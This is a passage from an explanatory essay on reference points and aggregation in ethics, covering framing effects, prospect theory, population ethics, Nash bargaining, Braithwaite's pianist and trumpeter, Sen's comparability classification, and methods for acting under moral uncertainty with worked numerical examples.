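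Defenders of the reset can reply that constant guilt rarely produces the 20% gift. People who feel terrible about something tend to avoid the subject or find reasons to stop believing in it, so the realistic alternative to giving 5% may be giving nothing. That seems plausible for many people, but the commenter knew others who thought the world was in a very bad state and still helped readily when someone pointed out that they could. The reset probably makes some people do more and others less, and we can't tell from the algebra which group is larger.

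### Gains, losses and hidden baselines

Experiments show that moving zero can change people's choices even when they aren't looking for an option that is merely good enough. In 1981 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. Half the participants read the programmes' outcomes described as lives saved, and the other half read them described as deaths.

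| Description | Certain programme | Risky programme |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 200 saved (72% chose this) | 1/3 chance that all 600 are saved, 2/3 chance that nobody is (28%) |
| Deaths | 400 die (22%) | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that all 600 die (78%) |

The programmes are the same in both rows. In the first row, zero is the death of all 600 people, so every result is a gain. In the second, zero is nobody dying, so every result is a loss. A large replication published in 2014 found the same effect, but about half as large. Some psychologists suspect that people read "200 saved" as "at least 200 saved", though others have found the effect even when the wording says "exactly".

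In prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's explanation, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. Each additional life or dollar matters less the further it is from that point, which accounts for the disease results. Losses also matter more than equal gains, perhaps about twice as much. Suppose someone gives each dollar lost twice the weight of a dollar gained and is offered an even chance of winning $15 or losing $10. The gamble is worth ½ × 15 − ½ × 20 = −2.5, so they refuse. If they have already written off the $10, refusing counts as a gain of 10, while the gamble offers a gain of 25 or nothing, which averages 12.5. Now they accept, although each choice leads to the same amounts of money as before.

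Reference points also affect judgements of fairness. In 1986 Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler asked people about a company making a small profit in a town with high unemployment. When there was no inflation, 62% of respondents called a 7% wage cut unfair. Only 22% called a 5% raise unfair when inflation was 12%, although the workers' buying power fell by nearly as much.

Anyone who can choose the reference point in an argument therefore has an advantage. Duncan Sabien's *Setting the Zero Point* (2022) collects examples of people choosing it without saying so, often without noticing. A fall of seven units sounds minor from 87 to 80 but alarming from 2 to −5. In a strike, both sides may agree about how many lessons or operations people will miss. One side treats normal service as zero, so it sees the strikers as taking something away. The other treats decent pay and conditions as zero,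 so it sees the service as already failing before the strike.

In another of Sabien's cases, a company hires an engineer in San Francisco on a high salary, and after a year of working remotely the engineer moves to Oklahoma. Depending on the baseline, a pay cut would either take money the engineer has earned or end a contribution to San Francisco rent the engineer no longer pays. Similarly, whether image generators harm artists depends partly on whether the artists had a claim to the income they expected.

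Sabien's advice to name the zero and argue about it openly is good, but not every baseline is arbitrary. A thief who returns half the money has not made the owner better off, because the owner was entitled to all of it. Contracts and promises also create baselines. One reader of the essay remarked that cultures probably need shared zero points so that people have something simple to rely on.

A neutral description of a moral question usually includes the change but not the baseline it is measured from. An analyst could restate the strike as seven units of lost service against four units of better pay, and both sides might accept the figures. They would still have their original disagreement about who owed what to whom before the strike.

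### When the number of people changes

The essay's proof adds 1 to the value of each possible world. Adding 1 to each person's well-being is different, because worlds with more people gain more. Suppose a policy would lead to either 10 people with a well-being of 5 or 30 people with a well-being of 2. Adding 1 to each person's well-being would raise the total by 10 in the first world and by 30 in the second.

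| | 10 people at 5 | 30 people at 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Total on the original scale | 50 | 60 |
| Total after zero rises by 1 | 40 | 30 |
| Average on the original scale | 5 | 2 |
| Average after zero rises by 1 | 4 | 1 |

The larger population has the higher total on the original scale, but the totals are equal if zero rises by 0.5, and the smaller population has the higher total if zero rises by 1. If both populations were the same size, moving zero would not change which total was higher. Moving zero doesn't change the ranking by averages either, whatever the population sizes. But adding people at −9 to a world where everyone is at −10 raises the average, even though it only creates more misery.

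The total view therefore needs a meaningful zero. *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach* (Roberts, 2006) describes it as an independent norm against which to compare each person's utility, so that adding people may be desirable if they would be above it. Philosophers call this the neutral level, a term that covers two ideas. A life is neutral for the person living it if it is neither worth living nor worth avoiding. Adding a person is neutral for the world if it makes the world neither better nor worse, assuming nobody else is affected. Philosophers call the well-being at which this happens the critical level.

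The simplest view puts both at zero. This implies that 600 people at 0.1, whose lives are barely worth living, are better than 10 people at 5, because their total is 60 rather than 50. It also implies that for any population, however happy, a large enough population of people at 0.1 would be better. Derek Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion.

One way out is to raise the critical level. If it is 1, each person contributes their well-being minus 1, so the 600 people contribute −540 in total and the 10 happy ones contribute 40. But people at 0.5 now lower a world's total even though their lives are worth living. Adding 30 of them lowers it by 15, while adding one person in agony at −10 lowers it by 11. On this view it would be better to create the person in agony, which is at least as hard to accept as Parfit's conclusion.

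Many people think instead that adding a person is neutral across a whole range of well-being. Broome used an argument like the small-improvement argument about careers to show that "neutral" can't mean "exactly as good" here. A world with Ann at 4 is better than one with Ann at 2, so the two can't both be exactly as good as a world without her. The range makes more sense if the worlds with and without Ann can't be ranked. If every critical level from 0 to 1 is reasonable, the population of 30 is better at level 0 and the population of 10 is better at level 1, so neither is better overall.

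People's preferences between lotteries over lives do not reveal where zero is, so someone has to judge directly whether a life is worth living. In a related point, the commenter on the zero-point essay said they could never reset their own zero because it came from a sense of what makes existing acceptable.

This matters in the essay's own example, because eating less meat changes how many farm animals exist. Breeding 1,000 fewer hens raises the total by 1,000 if each hen's life is at −1, but lowers it by 1,000 if each is at +1. A reader can safely move the zero point for the value of the whole world for peace of mind, but moving it for each hen's well-being could reverse the argument for eating less meat.

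### Bargaining from a baseline

Zero also matters when people bargain, because each compares a proposed deal with what happens if there is no deal. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed choosing the outcome that maximises

(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂),

where u₁ and u₂ are the two people's utilities from the deal, and d₁ and d₂ are their utilities if they fail to agree. Only deals that leave neither person below the baseline are eligible.

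Suppose the possible deals are (2, 8) and (5, 4), with the first person's utility written first.

| | (2, 8) | (5, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Product of gains from a baseline of (0, 0) | 2 × 8 = 16 | 5 × 4 = 20 |
| Product of gains from a baseline of (−4, 0) | 6 × 8 = 48 | 9 × 4 = 36 |
| Sum of utilities | 10 | 9 |

Nash's rule selects (5, 4) when the baseline is (0, 0). If failing to agree becomes worse for the first person, so that the baseline is (−4, 0), the rule selects (2, 8), and the first person gets a worse deal because they have more to fear from a breakdown. Maximising the sum gives (2, 8) from either baseline. If the parties can also agree on lotteries, Nash's rule selects a two-thirds chance of (5, 4) and a one-third chance of (2, 8) from (0, 0), but still selects (2, 8) for certain from (−4, 0).

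Adding 10 to all the first person's utilities, including the one for no deal, would leave every product the same. The choice changes only when the consequences of failing to agree change. The product also needs no common unit. Doubling the first person's utilities doubles both products in each row, so the choice stays the same, but the sums become 12 and 14 and now favour (5, 4). Comparing sums therefore requires a common unit, though it doesn't require a baseline as Nash's product does.

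Nash proved that only his rule satisfies four conditions:

1. No other available deal is better for one person without being worse for the other.
2. If the two people's situations are identical, they gain equally.
3. Rescaling either person's utilities does not change the deal.
4. Removing deals that the rule did not choose does not change the one it did. Nash's condition shares the name "independence of irrelevant alternatives" with Arrow's but is a different requirement.

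To prove this, we rescale both people's utilities so that the baseline is (0, 0) and the deal with the highest product is (1, 1). No available deal can then have a sum above 2, because a lottery with a small chance of that deal and a large chance of (1, 1) would have a product above 1, the maximum. If every deal with a sum of up to 2 were available, the situation would be symmetrical, so the first two conditions would select (1, 1). The fourth condition ensures that removing the deals that aren't actually available doesn't change this choice, and the third ensures that undoing the rescaling doesn't either.

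In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) tested whether people find the product more appealing than the sum. In one problem, proposals would save three equal groups money on medical visits. One proposal saved them $1, $101 and $101, and another saved each group $51. The first has the higher sum, 203 against 153, but the second has a much higher product. When the two rules disagreed and people saw only the numbers, 116 of 216 answers matched the product and 37 matched the sum. Charts strengthened the preference for the product.

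Asking for the "best compromise" may have encouraged people to look for something every group could accept. All the proposals were improvements over a fixed baseline. The study therefore supports the product as a way to share gains, but does not show whether people think someone with a worse fallback should get less.

### The pianist and the trumpeter

The philosopher Richard Braithwaite applied this kind of reasoning to a moral problem in a lecture at Cambridge in December 1954. In *Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher* (1955), he tried to divide the evenings fairly between two neighbours who can hear each other play, Luke on classical piano and Matthew on jazz trumpet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* (2021) gives their utilities as follows.

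| What happens in an evening | Luke's utility | Matthew's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Only Luke plays | 1 | 2/9 |
| Only Matthew plays | 1/2 | 1 |
| Neither plays | 1/6 | 0 |
| Both play | 0 | 1/9 |

Luke and Matthew would each like to play alone. But the worst result for Luke is both playing at once, while Matthew prefers that to silence. If they fail to agree and both play, Luke suffers more, which gives Matthew a threat advantage.

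Braithwaite also needed a common unit, because he wanted the two men to benefit equally. He compared two strategies for each man. The first is cautious and guarantees him as much as possible, while the second holds his neighbour to the neighbour's guaranteed minimum. Braithwaite assumed that switching from the first to the second, while the neighbour stays cautious, is worth the same to both men. On these numbers, Luke would gain 0.368 from the switch and Matthew 0.307, so one unit of Matthew's utility counts as 1.2 units of Luke's.

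Suppose Luke plays alone on a share p of evenings and Matthew plays alone on the rest. Compared with both playing every night, Luke gains (1 + p)/2 and Matthew gains 1.2 × (8 − 7p)/9. The two gains are equal when p = 17/43, so Luke gets 17 evenings for every 26 of Matthew's.

Other rules give different answers for the same two men. David Gauthier's rule, for example, gives each man the same fraction of the most he could gain.

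| Rule | Baseline | Luke's share of evenings |
|---|---|---|
| Highest sum of utilities | None needed | 0% |
| Nash's product | Both play | 1/14, or 7% |
| Equal gains, with utilities as in the first table | Both play | 7/23, or 30% |
| Nash's product | Neither plays | 13/42, or 31% |
| Gauthier's rule | Both play | 4/11, or 36% |
| Braithwaite's rule | Both play | 17/43, or 40% |

Changing the baseline from noise to silence more than quadruples Luke's share under Nash's rule. The choice of unit also affects the shares. If one unit of Matthew's utility counted as 1.5 of Luke's, a rule of equal gains would give each man half the evenings.

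Patrick Suppes (1958), in his *Review of Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher*, admired Braithwaite's project but doubted his choice of unit. Braithwaite defended the unit mainly with geometry, which Suppes thought might not persuade the two quarrelling bachelor musicians in Braithwaite's example. Suppes also answered a philosopher who had laughed at "such absurd computations". He compared the example to a mechanics textbook exercise about the speed of a car on an icy road, which no driver would work out.

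*Justice as Fairness* (Rawls, 1958) raises a more serious objection in a footnote. Suppose Matthew plays the drums and doesn't care whether Luke is playing the violin at the same time. Matthew then loses nothing if they fail to agree, so on Braithwaite's analysis it is fair for him to drum whenever he likes. "To each according to his threat advantage is hardly the principle of fairness," Rawls wrote. He thought Braithwaite was wrong to accept the men's preferences and positions as given, which Rawls's veil of ignorance later ruled out. *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle* (Otsuka, 2025) quotes a later passage in which Rawls lists threat advantage with political power, wealth and native endowments among the things that should not determine political justice.

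An arbitrator has to offer something both men will accept, and Matthew has no reason to accept less than he could get by making noise. This defence of Braithwaite gives a good reason to expect Matthew to do well, but it does not make the result fair. Rawls had no objection to game theory as an account of how rational egoists might behave. If the building had a rule against playing without a neighbour's consent, silence would be the baseline and much of Matthew's advantage would disappear. Somebody has to decide whether there should be such a rule, as the railway company did for its smoker, and the product formula can only be used to work out the consequences of that decision.

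Removing threats does not necessarily help Luke, though. Maximising the sum of utilities ignores the baseline and gives him no evenings, because these utilities add up to 1.5 when only Matthew plays and 1.22 when only Luke does. Barry (1979), in *Don't Shoot The Trumpeter*, also criticises the proposed solutions for all assuming that the thing to divide is utility rather than opportunity. If the men are dividing chances to play, it is no longer obvious why the number of evenings Luke gets should depend on how much he minds the trumpet.

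### Which comparisons each rule needs

Aggregation rules, including the sum and the product, differ in the information they use about people. In 1970 Sen began to classify rules by the comparisons they require, partly to find a way around Arrow's theorem. He replaced Arrow's rankings with utility functions and asked which changes to the numbers should not affect the result. For example, if nobody can tell whether Ann is better off than Bob, adding 100 to Ann's utility for every option should not affect it.

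The table follows Roberts's account. The rules in the last column have to meet all of Arrow's conditions, restated for utilities, except the ban on dictators.

| What can be compared between people | Changes that make no difference | Rules this allows |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, and each person has only a ranking | Any change that keeps each person's own order | Only dictatorship |
| Nothing, but each person's own gains can be compared | A separate positive multiplier and constant for each person | Only dictatorship |
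| Levels: who is better off | The same order-preserving change for everyone | Maximin |
| Units: who gains more | The same multiplier for everyone, but separate constants | The sum of utilities |
| Levels and units | The same multiplier and constant for everyone | Either of these |
| Levels, units and zero | The same multiplier for everyone, and no constant | Also totals for populations of different sizes |

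Replacing rankings with von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities (second row) adds much information about each person but, surprisingly, doesn't avoid Arrow's result unless people's utilities can also be compared with each other, as Sen proved. In *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, Blackorby and Bossert (2004) consider such comparisons the most promising way to avoid the result.

The council's majority cycle shows how they help. These invented utilities match the councillors' rankings of the three bullets.

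| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Councillor 1 | 10 | 8 | 3 |
| Councillor 2 | 1 | 10 | 4 |
| Councillor 3 | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| Sum | 16 | 18 | 17 |
| Lowest utility | 1 | 0 | 3 |

Majority voting still produces a cycle, but the sum ranks B first, then C, then A, and maximin ranks C first, then A, then B. Neither of these two rules produces a cycle here or has a dictator.

In the same example, if councillor 3's utilities all rise by 5, every sum rises by 5 and B stays ahead. But the lowest utilities become 1, 5 and 3, so maximin switches from C to B. Maximin therefore requires comparing where different people's zeros lie, and the sum does not. If councillor 3's utilities triple instead, the sums become 26, 18 and 37, so the sum switches from B to C. Taking the square root of every original number keeps all the levels in the same order, so maximin still picks C, but the sum again switches from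 B to C.

With further conditions, what can be compared between people almost determines the rule. If only units are comparable and the rule must treat everyone alike, it has to rank options by the sum of utilities whenever the sums differ. If only levels are comparable, and the rule must treat everyone alike and give people with less utility at least as much weight as people with more, the result is maximin. Someone who can compare both levels and units still has to choose between the two rules, so classifying what is comparable doesn't settle the dispute between Harsanyi and Rawls, even though these results can make it look like a dispute about measurement.

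Many people care whether everyone is destitute or everyone is rich. Roberts points out that even comparing levels and units of utility cannot settle this, since adding a constant to everyone's utility changes neither comparison. A rule that uses only these comparisons also cannot become more averse to inequality as inequality increases. Suppose two people at 10 and 10 are exactly as well off overall as two people at 8 and 14. Rescaling everyone's utilities around 10 implies that 9 and 12 are just as good, and so are 6 and 18. So a society that accepts a loss of 2 for one person in return for a gain of 4 for the other must also accept a loss of 4 for a gain of 8.

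When zero has a fixed meaning, the analyst can no longer add constants to the scale, so a rule can treat utilities differently depending on which side of a threshold they fall. For instance, if 7 is the least anyone needs for a decent life, a rule can accept a fall from 10 to 8 and reject a fall from 10 to 6. Blackorby and Bossert describe a family of rules that can give extra weight to utilities below zero. If negative utilities count double, 3 and 3 score 6 while −2 and 9 score 5, so the rule prefers the first pair even though its plain sum is lower. Adding 2 to every utility reverses the ranking, because 5 and 5 score 10 while 0 and 11 score 11. People who use such a rule have to defend their choice of zero as carefully as their choice of rule. In *Information Invariance in Variable-Population Social-Choice Problems*, Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2001) examine how far the classification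 extends to populations of different sizes.

Adding 5 to councillor 3's utilities could mean that the councillor became better off or that the analyst moved the zero point of the scale. Sen's framework represents both with the same numbers, so a rule that ignores the change of zero must also ignore the improvement. The philosopher Jacob Nebel has developed an alternative that replaces the numbers with the levels of well-being they stand for, which separates real changes from changes in the unit of measurement.

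Roberts also distinguishes comparisons that are meaningless from comparisons that people merely lack the information to make. If it makes no sense to say that Luke suffers more from the noise than Matthew does, no survey can help an arbitrator add up their utilities. When the comparison is meaningful but hard to make, the arbitrator can estimate it, and Roberts argues that such estimates can overcome some of the limits on aggregation rules.

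## Moral disagreement as uncertainty between theories

Adding up two people's utilities requires a common unit, and the same difficulty arises for one person who is unsure which moral theory is right. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, propose handling such doubt in much the same way as expected utility theory handles doubt about facts. The person gives each moral theory a credence, a degree of belief between 0 and 1, so that the credences add up to 1. They then score each action under each theory for choiceworthiness, meaning the strength of the reasons for choosing it. An action's expected choiceworthiness is the average of its scores, weighted by the credences:

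c(T₁) × T₁(action) + c(T₂) × T₂(action) + …

The person should choose the action with the highest average.

In one of the book's examples, a doctor named Susan has one vial of a drug and two dying patients, a woman named Anne and a chimpanzee named Charlotte. The whole vial would cure Charlotte but leave Anne with a disability. Half the vial would leave either patient with slightly less than half of full health. Susan thinks it equally likely that a chimpanzee's welfare counts for nothing and that it counts as much as a human's.

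| | Chimpanzee welfare counts for nothing | Chimpanzee welfare counts fully | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to Anne | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Split the vial | 49 | 98 | 73.5 |
| All to Charlotte | 0 | 100 | 50 |

Splitting the vial is slightly wrong under both theories, because each ranks another option a little higher. But both other options risk a serious wrong, so splitting seems the sensible choice. Susan would not split the vial if she followed the theory she finds most likely, or if she chose the option most likely to be right.

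Another fault of following the most likely theory is that the verdict depends on how theories are divided. Suppose someone has 60% credence in utilitarianism and 40% in a theory that forbids killing one person to save ten. Under this rule, they should kill the one. If they then notice that their utilitarianism comes in two versions and give each 30%, the theory that forbids killing becomes the most likely, so they should not kill, although both versions of utilitarianism recommend it. Splitting a theory in this way makes no difference to a weighted average.

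### Why nobody has to be refuted

Splitting the vial has the highest average for any credence in full chimpanzee welfare between about 2% and 96%. So a colleague who is 95% sure that chimpanzees count for nothing and another who is 95% sure that they count fully should both split it, even though they still disagree about chimpanzees.

The main reason to expect the method to calm a dispute is that neither side has to win the argument, and each can see how far the other would have to move before the decision changed. People also have a reason to accommodate a view they think is probably wrong. If the matter is minor according to a theory with 51% credence but grave according to one with 49%, the weighted average can favour the less likely theory.

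The method requires people to admit some doubt, because someone who gives their own theory a credence of 1 gets only that theory's verdict back. MacAskill and colleagues argue that almost nobody is entitled to such certainty, because ethics is difficult and equally thoughtful people disagree about it. They also argue that people are generally overconfident, citing research in which people who called themselves 98% certain were wrong about 30% of the time. That research used questions with known answers, so extending the finding to ethics is an inference, though a plausible one.

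### Theories without a common unit

The average makes sense only if one unit of choiceworthiness is the same size under every theory. Susan's two theories meet this condition because both give the same weight to Anne's health. Other theories have no such common point, or have several that imply different conversions between their units.

MacAskill and colleagues discuss Brian Hedden's calculation about a policy that would raise the world's population from 6 billion to 24 billion and halve average happiness. If average happiness is now 1, the policy lowers the average by 0.5 and raises the total by 6 billion. Suppose someone is unsure whether the average or the total matters, and counts one unit of each as equally important. They should then support the policy unless they are more than 99.99999999% sure of the average view. If they instead set the units so that the two theories had equal stakes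 in a world of, say, 10¹⁰⁰ people, the average view would determine almost every real decision.

Even similar theories can be hard to put on a common scale. Suppose a utilitarian values a life by its length in years, and a prioritarian, who gives extra weight to the worse off, values it by the square root of its length. Extending a life from 16 years to 25 is worth 9 units to the utilitarian and 1 to the prioritarian. Extending a life from 64 years to 73 is also worth 9 to the utilitarian, but only about 0.54 to the prioritarian. One prioritarian unit therefore equals 9 utilitarian units if the scales are matched on the first extension, and about 16.5 if they are matched on the second.

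Theories that forbid something absolutely cause more trouble. Suppose Doug can save ten lives by telling a lie. He is 99% sure of utilitarianism but has 1% credence in a theory on which lying is infinitely wrong. Lying then has an expected choiceworthiness of minus infinity, and it would even if his credence in that theory were one in a trillion. If he also has a tiny credence in a theory on which letting the ten die is infinitely wrong, both options score minus infinity and the formula can't rank one above the other.

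MacAskill and colleagues answer that infinite stakes cause the same breakdown in decisions under factual uncertainty, since nobody can rule out an infinitely good heaven that admits only churchgoers. This is true, but it will not reassure people who hoped to settle a dispute this way. Even with finite numbers, whoever claims the highest stakes gets the most influence, so people can gain influence by calling their cause a thousand times more important, without giving a better argument for it.

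### Rescaling to equal variance

In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020) propose rescaling each theory's scores so that every theory has the same variance, the average squared distance from the mean. The simplest way is to subtract a theory's mean score from each of its scores and divide the result by the standard deviation, the square root of the variance. Statisticians call the results z-scores and use them to compare quantities measured in different units.

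The table applies this to an example from the book, with 50% credence in each theory.

| | Theory 1 | Theory 2 | Average | Theory 1, rescaled | Theory 2, rescaled | Average, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0.82 | −1.41 | −0.30 |
| B | 9 | 90 | 49.5 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| C | 0 | 100 | 50 | −1.41 | 0.82 | −0.30 |

With the original numbers, C wins narrowly, but only because Theory 2's scores are ten times as large. If the theories have no common unit, that difference in size is meaningless. After rescaling, B wins comfortably because it is close to the best option under both theories.

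The aim is to give theories "equal say", so that two theories with the same credence influence decisions equally. The philosopher Ted Lockhart had earlier suggested matching each theory's best and worst scores instead. In this example that also selects B, but it favours theories that sort nearly every action into two groups. Suppose a murderer is at Sophie's door, and she can save her family by lying. She is 99% sure of a form of utilitarianism whose scale runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives, and has 1% credence in an absolute ban on lying. Lockhart's rule makes the ban's gap between lying and not lying as large as that whole scale, so she should tell the truth, even if her credence in the ban were 0.000001%.

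Cotton-Barratt and colleagues offer two more general arguments for equalizing variance. The first treats each theory's list of scores as a point in space, with one dimension for each option. A theory that scores all options equally has no influence on any decision, so they measure a theory's influence by its distance from the nearest point where all scores are equal. Ordinary straight-line distance from that point is proportional to the standard deviation, so equal influence means equal variance. The second argument is based on how much a small increase in credence in a theory would be expected to improve decisions by that theory's own standard. Only equal variance makes that improvement the same for every theory.

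Neither argument is decisive. Other mathematical definitions of distance lead to Lockhart's rule or to matching the average distance from the median. The second argument supports matching the average difference between pairs of options if we count only how often extra credence changes a decision, not how much the change matters. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge all this and recommend variance tentatively.

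### What equal say leaves out

A more basic objection is that fairness is owed to people, not theories. If a choice is trivial according to utilitarianism, its score should reflect that. MacAskill and colleagues accept this where theories can be compared, and recommend rescaling only where they can't. In their view, there is no fact in those cases about which theory has more at stake, so rescaling doesn't distort anything.

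That defence depends on which options the analyst uses to calculate the variance. If the analyst uses only the options available in the current decision, the method ignores how much is at stake, even according to a single theory. With two options, rescaling always turns a theory's scores into 1 and −1, whether the choice is between a pinprick and no pinprick or between a massacre and peace. The option with more credence behind it then wins, so the method reduces to the rule that failed in Susan's case. If three equally credible theories ranked three options as the councillors ranked their bullets, comparing the options in pairs would produce the same cycle.

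Using every decision a person might face avoids this, because a theory can then give large differences to some decisions and small ones to others. But nobody can list all those decisions or say how likely each is. The article prefers this broad version as an account of what is correct, even if people can't use it in practice. The book tentatively prefers the narrow version, partly because people can at least estimate it.

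The result also depends on how the analyst counts options. In one of the book's examples, two theories each have a variance of 54 across four options. Dividing one option into two that do not differ morally raises the variances to 59.2 and 66.2, so the theories no longer have equal influence on the result. The book's solution is to give each option a size and divide that size when the option is divided. This works arithmetically, but someone has to choose the sizes, which is a less visible version of choosing which options to list.

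### Rankings, gaps and bargaining

Some theories only rank actions, without indicating how much better one is than another. For these, MacAskill and colleagues use the Borda count, with the credence in each theory replacing the number of voters. An action's score under a theory is the number of actions ranked below it minus the number ranked above it.

Suppose a trolley is about to kill five people. Sophie can do nothing, flick a switch so that it kills one person instead, or push a large man in front of it. She has 40% credence in utilitarianism, 30% in a simple Kantian theory and 30% in a more sophisticated one.

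| | Ranking | Credence |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | Switch, push, nothing | 40% |
| Simple Kantianism | Nothing, then switch and push tied | 30% |
| Sophisticated Kantianism | Nothing, switch, push | 30% |

Multiplying each score by the credence in percent gives totals of 50 for flicking the switch, 40 for doing nothing and −90 for pushing, so she should flick the switch. But if the switch works equally well to the left or right and she counts these as separate options, each gets 50 and doing nothing gets 60, so she should do nothing. Counting each direction as half an option restores the first answer.

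Under this method, removing a losing option can also change the winner. The same thing happens in voting, where people can exploit it by misreporting their rankings. MacAskill and colleagues reply that theories can't lie. This is a good reply for one person thinking alone, but a council using the method would have to get its rankings and credences from people, who could misreport them.

Other theories leave some pairs of options unranked. The book suggests considering every way of filling the gaps with numbers and ranking one option above another only if it ranks higher in every case, as with the sets of utility functions for incomparable careers. Modest gaps do little harm, but a theory with many gaps can prevent almost every comparison.

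Suppose someone is 99.99% sure of utilitarianism and has 0.01% credence in a theory on which nobody's welfare is comparable with anybody else's. They can save a hundred lives, worth 1,000,000 on the utilitarian scale, or cure a different person's headache, worth 1. One way to fill the other theory's gaps assigns a trillion to curing the headache and 1 to saving the lives. Curing the headache then has the higher credence-weighted average, while other ways of filling the gaps favor saving the lives, so the two options can't be ranked. The book's solution is to rescale each filled-in version to equal variance, after which saving the lives always ranks higher. This gives the right answer here by limiting how much can be at stake under any theory, so the objections to rescaling apply to it too.

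Another approach treats the theories as parties to a negotiation. The essay *Intertheoretic utility comparison* classes Nash's bargaining solution as a "collective" rescaling, because each theory's scale depends on the other theories and the credences assigned to them. Rescaling to equal variance, by contrast, treats each theory separately.

In the example with options A, B and C, Nash's product selects B when the baseline is zero for both theories, since 9 × 90 = 810 and the other products are zero. But it is unclear what failing to agree would mean for two theories held by one person. Matthew could threaten to play his trumpet, but a moral theory has no obvious equivalent. If the baseline is instead what the person would do by default, and that is A, the method selects A, because every alternative is worse according to Theory 1.

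According to the essay, any method that respects unanimity and avoids a dictator depends on irrelevant alternatives and is vulnerable to lying, with or without bargaining. The essay also describes the joint search for a principled way to rescale theories separately as having failed "in a certain sense". The published article gives a more hopeful assessment, but it too shows that several methods could reasonably be said to give theories equal say.

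### When credence depends on the action

So far each theory has had the same credence for every action. Szabo and Modgil (2025), in *Accounting for Context*, argue that credence should vary between actions, because a theory may be easier to apply to some than to others. They imagine a small firefighting robot in a burning hospital, in a country under military blockade. The left room holds scarce insulin, the right room holds an unconscious patient, and the robot has time for only one.

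Utilitarianism assigns 1 to the left room and 0 to the right, because the insulin could save many diabetics if the blockade continues. A rule to fight fires where someone is in immediate danger assigns 0 to the left room and 3 to the right. The initial credences are 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in the rule.

The robot has little time or computing power, so it may be wrong about the blockade. Szabo and Modgil therefore give its utilitarian estimate for the left room a reliability of 0.1, and every other estimate a reliability of 1. The adjusted credences come from two steps:

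1. For each room and theory, take whichever is smaller, the initial credence or the reliability. For the left room this gives 0.1 for utilitarianism and 0.4 for the rule.
2. Scale the results so that they add up to 1. The left room's credences become 0.2 and 0.8, and the right room's stay at 0.6 and 0.4.

The left room then scores 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2, and the right room scores 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 3 = 1.2, so the robot saves the patient. It would also save the patient with fixed credences, because the left room would then score only 0.6.

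The adjustment does change the decision in another of their examples, which replaces the rule with "two-level" utilitarianism. Under this theory, the robot follows a rule about saving lives where one applies and calculates consequences where none does. The robot's computing power is now so limited that only the score based on the rule is reliable. This time the adjusted credences are calculated by multiplying each initial credence by the reliability and then scaling the results.

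| | Score for left room | Score for right room | Credence for left room | Credence for right room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.13 |
| Two-level utilitarianism | 4 | 3 | 0.4 | 0.87 |
| Weighted average | 2.2 | 2.61 | | |

Both theories favour the left room, yet the right room wins. This violates the weak Pareto principle, the unanimity condition in Arrow's theorem. Szabo and Modgil prove that a broad class of methods can violate it when credences can vary by action in this way. A weighted average never violates it if credences are fixed across actions.

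They call this a form of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every group reverses in the combined data. They illustrate it with university admissions, and the robot's numbers fit the example exactly. Suppose a strict department admits 10% of women and no men, and a generous one admits 40% of women and 30% of men. If 60% of the women but only 13% of the men apply to the strict department, and the rest apply to the generous one, the university admits 22% of women and 26% of men. Women do better than men in both departments but worse overall. In the same way, the right room gets most of its weight from the theory that gives high scores to both rooms.

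Szabo and Modgil conclude that the violation is not a problem, but the comparison with admissions suggests that it is. Anyone who wants to know whether the departments favour men should look at each department, because the overall figures mainly reflect where people applied. By the same reasoning, the theories' unanimous verdict is a better guide than an average that mainly reflects which theory was used to judge which room.

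The adjustment also seems to treat doubt about a fact, whether the blockade will last, as doubt about morality. A utilitarian can account for the robot's uncertainty by giving the insulin a lower expected value, and has no reason to become less utilitarian about one room. With fixed credences, adjusting the scores in this way could never overturn a preference that both theories still shared.

### A constant that stops being harmless

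A calculation that is not in Szabo and Modgil's paper shows another drawback of varying the credences. If we subtract 10 from both utilitarian scores in the robot's original case, the left room gets −9 and the right room −10. The left room still scores 1 higher under utilitarianism, and in ordinary expected utility theory subtracting such a constant would not affect the choice.

| | Left room | Right room | Robot goes |
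|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores, fixed credences | 0.6 | 1.2 | Right |
| Original scores, varying credences | 0.2 | 1.2 | Right |
| Utilitarian scores minus 10, fixed credences | −5.4 | −4.8 | Right |
| Utilitarian scores minus 10, varying credences | −1.8 | −4.8 | Left |

With fixed credences, both totals fall by 0.6 × 10 = 6, and the right room stays ahead by 0.6. With varying credences, the left room's total falls by only 0.2 × 10 = 2, while the right room's still falls by 6. Subtracting more than 2.5 sends the robot left.

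So the patient's life depends on where someone happened to put zero on the utilitarian scale. The method can avoid this only if zero means the same thing under every theory, which is a stronger requirement than a common unit. Zero would have to mean something like "neither right nor wrong", and a utilitarian who only compares actions with each other has no such point. Rescaling to equal variance doesn't supply one either, because it matches the spread of the scores without setting where they are centred.

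### Estimates and commitments

All these methods treat a moral view as an estimate that could be mistaken. Some philosophers, called non-cognitivists, deny that moral judgements are beliefs and take them to be something like desires or plans. If they are right, it is unclear what a credence of 0.6 in utilitarianism would be. It can't simply be the strength of a desire, because people can be unsure that something is very important or sure that it is only slightly important, and a single strength can't represent both confidence and importance.

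MacAskill and colleagues see this as a difficulty for non-cognitivism, since people are plainly unsure about moral questions. Some non-cognitivists answer that moral doubt is doubt about what an improved version of oneself would want. Beliefs about what that improved self would want can have credences, so even these non-cognitivists may be able to use the weighted average.

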